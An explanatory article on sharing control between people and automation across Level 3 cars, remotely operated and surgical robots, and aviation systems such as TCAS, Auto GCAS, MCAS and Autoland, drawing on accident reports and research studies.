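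The standard should make it harder to sell a poor system, but it will also raise costs. 蔺 quotes Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher in Beijing, who expects Level 3 to reach large-scale use between late 2026 and the end of 2027. That forecast is optimistic, given that Level 3 had two conditionally approved models in 2025.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum also moved beyond lane-keeping systems, adopting what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to summaries of the negotiations in *Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), these rules rely less on fixed pass-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale. China's delegate said her country's corresponding regulation builds on the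 UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

### Who is responsible during the handover

The UN's rules, published on EUR-Lex, keep responsibility with the driver at Level 2. At Level 3 it has to shift, because a manufacturer can hardly tell drivers they may look away and then blame them for doing so. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. Reuters is more cautious, citing a law journal article that calls it murky whether the driver or the carmaker is responsible.

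Being "liable" for a crash can mean several things. In Germany, the registered keeper of a car is liable to victims whether or not an automated system was driving, so the keeper's insurer normally pays first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer by showing that the product was defective. This puts more of the eventual cost on manufacturers, but a victim's claim doesn't automatically go to them. Criminal responsibility is a separate matter. UN Regulation 157 covers neither, since it sets technical conditions for approving a car and leaves drivers' duties to national law.

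Responsibility is hardest to assign when a car crashes in the seconds after a handover request. If the car hits a stationary lorry six seconds after the request and the driver has not touched the controls, the system was still driving and was required to brake. If the driver grabs the wheel after three seconds and swerves into another car, the driver had control but could argue that the request came too late or without enough information. If the driver ignores the request and a van hits the car from behind after it stops in its lane, both the driver and the manufacturer would have to explain their part in the crash.

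German law requires the driver to take over "without undue delay" after a request, but does not give a number of seconds. It also requires the driver to take over without a request when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope. This leaves open how much a person who is allowed to look away should notice. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about criminal offences. It protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, until a set period after the takeover request runs out.

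The data recorder that the United Nations requires helps establish who was in control at a given moment, but not whether a reasonable driver would have been ready to take over by then. Takeover research has not produced an agreed figure for how long drivers need. Courts may also divide responsibility, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the driver.

### Whether to skip Level 3

Some engineers and executives think manufacturers should go straight to Level 4, where no driver has to be ready to take over. To hand over control safely, a Level 3 car must detect when it is reaching its limits, keep driving while the driver prepares, and stop safely if the driver never responds. A manufacturer that can do this has already built much of what a Level 4 car needs on the same roads, but its car still depends on a distracted person. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving,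 told Reuters that the car would need to keep going for at least six seconds and "probably much more". He thinks it makes more sense for regulators to allow Level 4 in enough conditions to make it useful.

John Krafcik, a former head of the driverless taxi company Waymo, argues that carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 are finding that the benefits are not worth the effort. His experience is relevant, but Waymo's business depended on driverless cars. Paul Thomas of the supplier Bosch says only that the industry does not know whether Level 3 will ever make financial sense.

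The case for Level 3 rests on what the driver can do after the request. Suppose a car meets something it cannot handle every 100 kilometres, and one driver in a thousand fails to respond. The car would then have to stop by itself once every 100,000 kilometres. A car with the same abilities but nobody to take over would stop every 100 kilometres, unless remote staff could help it. Level 3 can therefore be a usable product well before Level 4 is, as long as the occasional automatic stop is safe enough. With a million such cars each driving 10,000 kilometres a year on motorways, there would still be 100,000 of those stops. (All these numbers are invented too.)

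Motorways are a good place to try this because they have no cyclists or oncoming cars, and the car usually has the driver's planned exit in its navigation system. It can announce the handover at that exit minutes in advance, since the regulation sets only a minimum warning time. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better AI to make the next generation of Level 3 more viable than the last, although it still forecasts slower growth for Level 3 than for Level 2.

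This makes a motorway system that works at 110 or 130 km/h reasonable to build, provided that it gives drivers plenty of notice for nearly all requests to take over and the car can reach the hard shoulder without help. The systems that Mercedes and BMW sold were not a test of that kind of product. But as manufacturers make unexpected requests rarer, drivers will get less practice at responding to them, and Bainbridge's warning about operators who take over only when something has gone wrong will apply to ordinary drivers.

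## Robots steered jointly by an operator and software

An operator and software can pass control of a remotely driven robot back and forth a dozen times in six minutes, whereas a Level 3 car hands over control only when it reaches a limit. On some robots, the operator and the software steer at the same time.

Such robots work in places too dangerous for people. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, plant workers with only brief training drove robots through the damaged buildings, often for hours and in protective suits. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin report in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) that the robots had some autonomous functions, but the operators steered entirely by hand because of a lack of trust in those functions.

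Neither the operator nor the software is good at every part of steering a robot. The operator sees the site through a camera, sometimes with a delay, and also has to tell colleagues what the robot finds. The software can drive down a mapped corridor without help but may get stuck at a box that is not on the map. Engineers combine the two by switching, where only one steers at a time, or by blending, where the software merges its own commands with the operator's.

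### The rule that triggers a switch

The robot that Chiou and colleagues used has two modes. In teleoperation, the operator steers with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks on a destination on a map, and the robot plans a route and drives there. Under human-initiative control, only the operator can switch modes. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes the robot's AI as having no authority to switch in this arrangement. Under mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the software have that authority.

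The software needs a way to tell when things are going badly. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination if nothing unexpected is in the way. The error, e, is the difference between that speed and the robot's actual speed. Because a robot often slows down briefly for good reasons, the software smooths the error over time:

new smoothed error = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

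A single bad reading therefore changes little. If the robot stops completely, the error e is 0.1 metres per second, the largest value the software uses. The smoothed error, starting from zero, would then pass the switching threshold of 0.07 on the twentieth such reading in a row. The researchers chose the threshold and the weights by replaying earlier runs and finding the values that best reproduced when operators themselves had switched.

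In a pilot test, this rule switched control far too often. The final version grades the error as small, medium or large, and switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing. A reversing robot is probably already backing away from a problem. The same rule applies whoever is driving, so the software can give control to the operator as well as take it. It announces each switch with an alarm and a synthetic voice.

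### Tests with a simulated robot and a real one

Chiou and colleagues first had 16 people drive a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner made autonomous driving unreliable. In another, the operators had to decide whether pairs of pictures showed the same object from different angles, which distracted them from driving.

Twelve people then drove a real robot through a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham in a mock disaster search. They looked for hazard signs and victims and marked them on a floor plan. A stuffed meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disrupted the laser's readings, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

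| Robot | Who could switch | Average time | Switches per run | Switches by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator | 419 seconds | 10.4 | 0 |
| Simulated | Either | 374 seconds | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulated | Software | 392 seconds | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Real | Nobody (joypad only) | 366 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Real | Operator | 328 seconds | 9.1 | 0 |
| Real | Either | 350 seconds | 15.1 | 3.4 |

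In the simulation, mixed-initiative control was 44 seconds faster than leaving the switching to the operator, and people rated it as less work. But the same people had done the operator-only runs in the same arena seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software started only about one in ten switches, and none for four of the 16 operators. Having the software available may still have helped operators concentrate on the pictures, since most said they trusted it to keep the robot moving.

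The test with the real robot controlled better for practice effects because people tried the three arrangements in different orders. Operators were clearly faster when they could switch than when they had only the joypad. Their speed with mixed-initiative control was in between, and the difference from either of the other arrangements could be due to chance.

Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a "conflict for control". Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it while the planner's destination was still the middle of the room. The software registered a large error and switched to autonomy, and the operators switched back. This would explain why operators switched about 11.7 times per run when the software could intervene, compared with 9.1 when it could not. Runs also took longer when the software switched more, though the software may have intervened more for people who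 were already struggling.

The software already had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before starting another, but this did not prevent the conflict. The researchers suggest that it should predict where the operator wants to go, provide the reasons for switching, and allow either the operator or the software to refuse a switch at a bad moment. Predicting the destination looks like the most useful change for an operator trying to read a sign, because in that case the software was measuring progress towards the wrong place.

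### When two good commands make a bad one

Blending avoids abrupt switches by calculating a single command:

u = (1 − a) × operator's command + a × robot's command

Here u is the command the motors carry out, and a is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the operator steers alone, and at a = 1 the robot does. The share can change from moment to moment. In a version by the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, the software predicts what the operator is trying to do, and a further rule sets a. The systematic review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a surgical robot called STAR that blends the surgeon's control with its own according to how certain the system is.

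This works well when both parties are heading for the same doorway and the software only has to smooth out an unsteady hand. It can fail when there are two good routes. Imagine a barrel straight ahead, with room to pass on both sides. The operator steers 15 degrees left (−15) and the robot 15 degrees right (+15). With equal shares:

u = 0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × 15 = 0

The robot drives straight into the barrel, although either command alone would have avoided it. Unequal shares do not necessarily help. For these two commands, u = 30a − 15, so if the robot must turn at least 10 degrees to clear the barrel, it hits it for any value of a between one-sixth and five-sixths. Either the operator or the software must have at least five-sixths of the control, at which point blending is not very different from switching.

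A better remedy is for the robot to plan around the operator's choice. If the operator steers left, the software looks for the best route on the left and blends the operator's command with it. But the software must infer the operator's intention correctly, and it still needs a rule for what to do if its sensors detect a hole on the left that the operator cannot see.

### Forces felt through the controls

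Another remedy is to have a motor push the joystick or steering wheel gently in the direction the software has chosen, so that the operator can feel it. The robot follows the position of the stick. At the barrel, the operator would feel the stick pushing to the right and could give way or push harder to the left. The two forces could still balance with the stick in the middle, but the operator would notice the resistance at once. With the blending formula, an operator holding the stick to the left might learn of the disagreement only when the camera showed the robot going straight on.

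The strength of the motor determines whether the operator or the software can overrule the other. If the operator can always push harder than the motor, the operator has the final say, though overruling the software takes some effort.

Designers can also try to work out in advance how much authority the software needs. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, treat the shared task as a game between the automation and a simplified model of a human. A computer searches for a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the modelled human does. If there is none, the designers can give the automation more information about the person or more power to act. For example, a car may only need to alert an inattentive driver if it detects the inattention early, but it must be able to brake if it detects it late. The guarantee depends on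 the accuracy of the human model, which came from a psychological simulation and not from observing drivers.

### How much surgical robots do alone

Most surgical robots are remote-controlled by an operator in the same room. A surgeon using the da Vinci, which has over 10,000 units in hospitals worldwide, moves hand controls at a console, and the robot's arms reproduce the movements inside the patient.

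Surgeons and engineers grade the autonomy of these robots from 0 to 5, by analogy with the levels for cars, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains. The usual version goes back to a 2017 article by Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
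| 1: robot assistance | Guides or limits the movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and can stop it |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes the decisions and operates | Supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

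The autonomy levels for surgical robots are defined differently from those for cars. At Level 3, a surgeon approves the plan before the robot starts, while a driver has to be ready to take over at short notice.

Most commercial surgical robots are still at Level 0, meaning the surgeon controls every movement, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

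### Eight gallbladders at Johns Hopkins

Research robots can do much more. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a da Vinci robot with new software completed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders without anyone steering it. The gallbladders had been removed from the pigs, and the software had not been trained on them.

The robot had to clip and cut the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. This took 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube. Errors accumulate over that many steps. If each step succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 17 in only 71% of operations.

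The researchers therefore trained the software to recover from mistakes. They recorded about 18,000 short demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the *SRT-H* project page. In some, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then corrected the error.

One part of the software, a planner, takes the camera's five latest images every three seconds and produces both a next step and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", along with a signal for which of the two to use. The other part turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement. In one run, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the planner's correction moved it so that it clipped only one. In other runs, the planner corrected an overshoot and a missed grasp.

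The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, reports that the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time but chose the right correction, from 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction need not be serious, because the planner issues a new instruction three seconds later. The robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, but was nearly 41% slower.

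Eight successful operations are encouraging but cannot establish a high success rate. A robot that failed in three of every ten operations would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight without a failure. People did not steer the robot, but they helped by loading clips and changing tools while it paused, as a surgical nurse would.

### The distance to a living patient

A gallbladder on a bench does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. The researchers used red dye to imitate blood, and the software still worked, but real blood can keep flowing from a cut vessel and hide it from view. Surgeons must also expose the two tubes beforehand and detach the gallbladder from the liver afterwards, and the robot attempted neither step. Exposing the tubes is important for safety because a surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct can injure the patient permanently.

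In 2022, the surgical robot STAR operated on four live pigs, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Blake Hannaford, a specialist in surgical robots, objected to an earlier study in which STAR stitched bowel. He told IEEE Spectrum for *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that people had placed the markers the robot relied on, and that surgeons often do this job in seconds with staplers. The researchers replied that they had chosen the task only to prove that a robot could handle soft tissue.

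People can use spoken commands, such as "move the left arm a bit to the left", to correct SRT-H while it works, according to The Robot Report. This gives the surgeon authority over the robot, but a correction is only useful if it comes before the scissors close. Like the driver of a Level 2 car, the surgeon would have to keep watching for mistakes, which would be tedious if the robot rarely made them.

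Results from 2026 suggest that reliability is still a problem even for small tasks. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* compared five control programs over 600 trials with a real robot. The best program succeeded in 80% of attempts to handle tissue and 60% of attempts to handle a needle. It always reached the needle and picked it up in 90% of attempts, but then passed it to a new grip only two times out of three, so most of the needle failures happened during that one movement. These tasks and robots differ from the ones at Johns Hopkins, so the lower figures do not contradict the eight successes there.

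Other studies give the robot a smaller role. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots that follow the thread while a surgeon sews, a job usually done by a human assistant, and concluded that such help is feasible. In *SurgeCount* (2026), a two-armed robot counts surgical sponges so that none is left inside the patient. An AI model chooses the robot's next action, but only after the previous one is finished and only in an order that a human-written protocol permits. The person exercises authority by setting these rules in advance, so nobody has to intervene at the right moment.

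### Who can overrule whom

The word "collaborative" may suggest an equal partnership, but few of these arrangements give person and machine equal authority:

| Arrangement | Who may decide to switch | Who prevails in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human-initiative switching | Operator | Operator |
| Software-only switching | Software | Software |
| Mixed-initiative switching | Either | Whoever switched last |
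| Blending by formula | Often neither; the formula sets the shares | The party with the larger share, or neither |
| Forces through the controls | No switch needed | Whoever pushes harder |
| SRT-H with spoken corrections | Surgeon | Surgeon, if quick enough |

Mixed-initiative switching comes closest to giving the operator and the software equal authority, since either may start a switch "at any moment" (*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, 2021). But the operator alone chooses the destination, and the software can take over only the driving. The software must also pause after each switch, and its designers decided in advance how large an error would justify taking control.

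Nearly equal authority also contributes to conflict for control. Chiou and colleagues attribute the conflict to each party being able to override the other, even when mistaken. The operator and the software had different goals and no rule about who had the last word, so they could only keep switching control back and forth.

Their strongest argument for letting software take control is that an operator may lose the connection or become incapacitated. But that only requires software that takes over when the operator stops responding, not software that can take the controls from someone who is using them. If designers also want to protect against an operator's mistakes, they could let the software block a command that is about to cause a collision, as some cars may do during a handover. The operators in Birmingham could then have read their hazard signs undisturbed, although anyone stuck in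 the narrow doorway would have had to press the button for help.

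## Aircraft systems that can overrule or replace the pilot

A few seconds of disagreement between aircraft or at the controls can kill everyone on board, so aviation has had to write rules about who has final authority. The robot tests in Birmingham had no such rule. The systems in service described here are conventional automation, whose logic engineers specified in advance without machine learning. They are relevant to AI because aviation has decades of experience deciding whether a person or a machine should prevail, including some decisions that turned out badly.

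### Advice that outranks the controller

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains how it works. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies to signals with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how many seconds remain until each one reaches its closest point.

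Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, and a synthetic voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

The pilots should reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. At that rate, or 25 feet per second, each aircraft moves about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. If two aircraft start at the same height and one climbs while the other descends, they pass about 1,500 feet apart. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the aircraft stay at the same height as each other.

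TCAS does not move the controls, so the pilots still fly the aircraft. The question in 2002 was whether they should follow its instructions when a controller told them to do the opposite.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone, and an unexpected flight arriving at a nearby airport meant he had to move between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him.

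BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident bureau, reconstructs what happened in the two cockpits:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | Busy with the late arrival |
| 43 | Instructor tells the pilot flying to descend | | Orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS calls "climb"; pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS calls "descend"; captain starts down about two seconds later | |
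| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | Descending | |
| 29 | Acknowledges the controller's second order | Descending | Repeats the order |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS calls for a faster descent | |
| 19 | Crew looks for the other aircraft | Descending | Places the Boeing to the right, though it is on the left |
| 13 | Descending | Reports a TCAS descent | Busy with the late arrival again |
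| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | Descending | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | | |

All 71 people died. The BFU names two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his order even though it contradicted TCAS. The crew was following its manual, which called controllers' instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one. The equipment maker's guide also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's crew followed its own manual, which conflicted with the Tupolev's by telling pilots to follow TCAS.

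Giving the controller priority over TCAS everywhere would not have solved this problem, because no controller had given the Boeing an order that conflicted with TCAS, and its captain would still have descended. Requiring pilots to ask the controller before following TCAS would have kept the Boeing level, but asking takes time, and this controller was busy at another screen.

### The rule, and how often pilots follow it

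A very similar conflict had occurred over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS then issued a climb instruction, but the crew kept descending towards a DC-10 that was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The crews saw each other and narrowly avoided a collision, though the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. The Japanese investigators' report was dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

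The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, then changed its procedures. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for putting TCAS first. A controller may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory and so may contradict it, and the advisories in the two aircraft are designed to complement each other. Pilots must therefore follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings about stalling, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS. A related requirement for airlines' operations manuals took effect in November 2003. A software version published in 2008 lets TCAS reverse its advice in more situations where one aircraft is following the other up or down.

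Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS advisories properly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, including 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots complied correctly with 38% to 55% of them, depending on the method and on when the researchers measured. The lowest figure allows too little time, because a pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs about three more to reach the required rate from level flight. When the researchers allowed for this, pilots were complying correctly with 55% of advisories after eight seconds, and responding in the right direction but too weakly to another 31%. For advisories to climb or descend, correct compliance was no higher than 33% by any method.

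The study did not investigate why. Many of the encounters it covers were also less delicate than Überlingen, since only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of them. Blajev and Drozdowski estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS still reduces the risk of mid-air collisions by a factor of about five, and they say better compliance would reduce it further. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews respond correctly.

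### Automatic rescue from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented, or unconscious after a tight turn has drained blood from the brain. Such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls.

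The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It also continually calculates an escape maneuver, in which it would roll the aircraft upright and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. It intervenes only when waiting longer would leave too little room for that maneuver, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

The necessary height can be surprisingly large. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second, and that about 4 g of its pull is left for bending its path upwards after gravity has taken its share. The radius of the curve is speed squared divided by acceleration:

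250² ÷ (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 metres

Levelling out from a 45-degree dive takes a height of about 29% of that radius, or 470 metres. If the jet first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 180 metres, so the system has to act at about 650 metres (2,100 feet), plus a margin. According to Popular Science, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet in two incidents over Nevada after the pilots lost consciousness. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

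Waiting this long also keeps Auto GCAS from getting in the way of fighter pilots, who dive towards the ground and fly low deliberately. If it intervened early, they would be tempted to switch it off. The system needs no action from pilots to work, but they can override it, according to Defence Blog. The override matters if the map is wrong or the pilot is acting on information the computer lacks.

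The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014. An Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in one early save, during a steep strafing attack, the system engaged "at the very last possible second". The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The counts may differ only because the two organisations last updated them at different times.

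Both organisations helped develop the system, and nobody can prove that every one of these pilots would have crashed without it. There is little doubt about those who were unconscious, such as one foreign trainee. The laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is much harder to check. A full assessment would also need to count the times the system intervened unnecessarily. The Air Force has nevertheless extended it to the F-35, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft.

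### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. When the nose was high, the engines tended to pitch the aircraft up more than regulators allow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

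MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches that adjust the stabiliser, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them. A pair of cut-out switches disabled both MCAS and the thumb switches.

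Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that a crew would treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a standard procedure, and respond within about four seconds. A 2020 report by a US House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook immediately to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with his thumb switches, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed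 control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. They did not tell the maintenance staff everything that had happened.

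After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the runaway stabiliser procedure, so the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information than the Lion Air crew. On 10 March 2019, shortly after they took off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the automated flight-control system MCAS pushed the nose down. After it did so again, the crew used the cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it. They apparently switched the electric system back on and briefly raised the nose. Five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off,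 killing all 157 people on board.

Others besides Boeing's designers made mistakes. Indonesian investigators criticised the maintenance and the coordination between the Lion Air pilots, and the US NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew's performance. These criticisms are fair, and the flight on the evening before the Lion Air crash shows that a crew could survive the fault. But the system could keep pushing the nose down as long as the sensor was wrong, and the pilots had to counter it every time.

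Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months or more. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and a pilot can always counter it by pulling the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

### A button for the passengers

Emergency Autoland, made by the US company Garmin, replaces a pilot who can no longer fly. Regulators first approved it in 2020, for a small Piper aircraft with a single pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a guarded button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding or if the cabin loses pressure, which can leave a pilot unconscious from lack of oxygen.

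The system chooses an airport based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel. It flies there, uses a synthetic voice to broadcast what the aircraft will do, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot who recovers can take back control by pressing the autopilot button.

The first reported use of Autoland in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Early reports said the pilot was incapacitated, because the system's synthetic voice had announced this on the radio. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said instead that two pilots were on board, with no passengers, and that both put on oxygen masks when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The company said Autoland engaged automatically, and the pilots decided to leave it on and monitor it because of the icing, the mountains and the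 unexplained loss of pressure.

The landing shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency flight, but not yet that it has rescued people with no capable pilot on board. It also reveals a weakness in the trigger, which activated the system based on cabin pressure even though the pilots were not incapacitated. This did no harm because the pilots knew what the system was doing and could have switched it off.

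### When giving the machine priority worked

Four conditions distinguish the systems that helped from the one that didn't:

| System | Trigger | Sensing | Override | What crews knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Seconds from closest approach | Exchanges data with the other aircraft's transponder | Pilots fly the manoeuvre and may refuse if it is unsafe | Contradictory rules before 2003, one rule since |
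| Auto GCAS | Last chance to pull up | Predicted path and terrain map | Available throughout | Pilots know that it may take control |
| MCAS (original) | High angle of attack, repeated without limit | One sensor | Thumb switches for a few seconds; cut-out switches for good | Nothing before the first crash, a reminder before the second |
| Autoland | Button, unresponsive pilot or lost cabin pressure | Satellite navigation and the aircraft's instruments | One button | Pilots know; passengers need a briefing |

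MCAS fell short on all four, so its failure alone doesn't show which matters most. The Überlingen collision helps to separate them because the trigger and sensing worked as designed, and the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But there was no shared rule that every crew had learned.

Pilots need to know about the override and be able to use it. The pilots on the flight before Lion Air 610 had the same bad sensor and survived because they cut MCAS off in time. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also used the cutoff switches, but by then they could not move the hand wheel that was supposed to replace the electric trim. Pilots have to rely on an override less often if the system activates only under narrow conditions. Requiring two sensors to agree before MCAS activated would probably have prevented both crashes.

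Four systems are too few to establish a general law, and after an accident people can usually find a missing condition to explain it. Still, the comparison suggests that neither the pilot nor the machine should always prevail. TCAS should have priority over a controller for about half a minute because it has better information about both aircraft, but it is poorly suited to deciding where an airliner should fly for the rest of the trip.

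### One pilot instead of two

Airlines might ask why they need two pilots if a machine can land an aircraft without one. EASA commissioned a group led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to study two ways to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests outside the cockpit or in a bunk. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the aircraft alone for the whole flight.

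EASA reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that letting one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might become incapacitated or fall asleep, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot might need several minutes to become fully alert after waking, whereas researchers usually measure takeover times in automated cars in seconds. Having only one pilot for the whole flight would be harder to justify, because there would be no second pilot to wake.

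Pilots' unions, which had campaigned against single-pilot cruise, welcomed the conclusion. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had both worked on aircraft for such flights. They argue that added technology, such as automatic emergency descents and sensors that monitor the pilot's alertness, could make up for the absent pilot. This is a reasonable research programme, but it does not refute a finding about existing cockpits. EASA's next step was to examine whether "smart cockpit" technology could make flights with two pilots safer.

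The Überlingen collision doesn't clearly support either side of the debate over single-pilot airliners. The Tupolev had five crew members in the cockpit, and one of them pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the aircraft kept descending. A second pilot can catch an error only if the first one listens. The Boeing's captain responded correctly while alone, as his copilot had just gone to the lavatory, which suggests that a lone pilot with a clear rule can perform well for half a minute. But that captain was awake and healthy, and a single-pilot airliner would also have to be safe if its pilot fell asleep or became ill.

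### Machine learning in the cockpit and control centre

Machine learning plays a much smaller role in flying than in reading mammograms. In September 2026, EASA said the industry was exploring AI assistance for aircrew and air traffic controllers, and expected near-term uses to be incremental. European aviation has already introduced early AI tools for speech recognition, passenger support and traffic flow, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024). Assistants that could share a pilot's decisions are further off.

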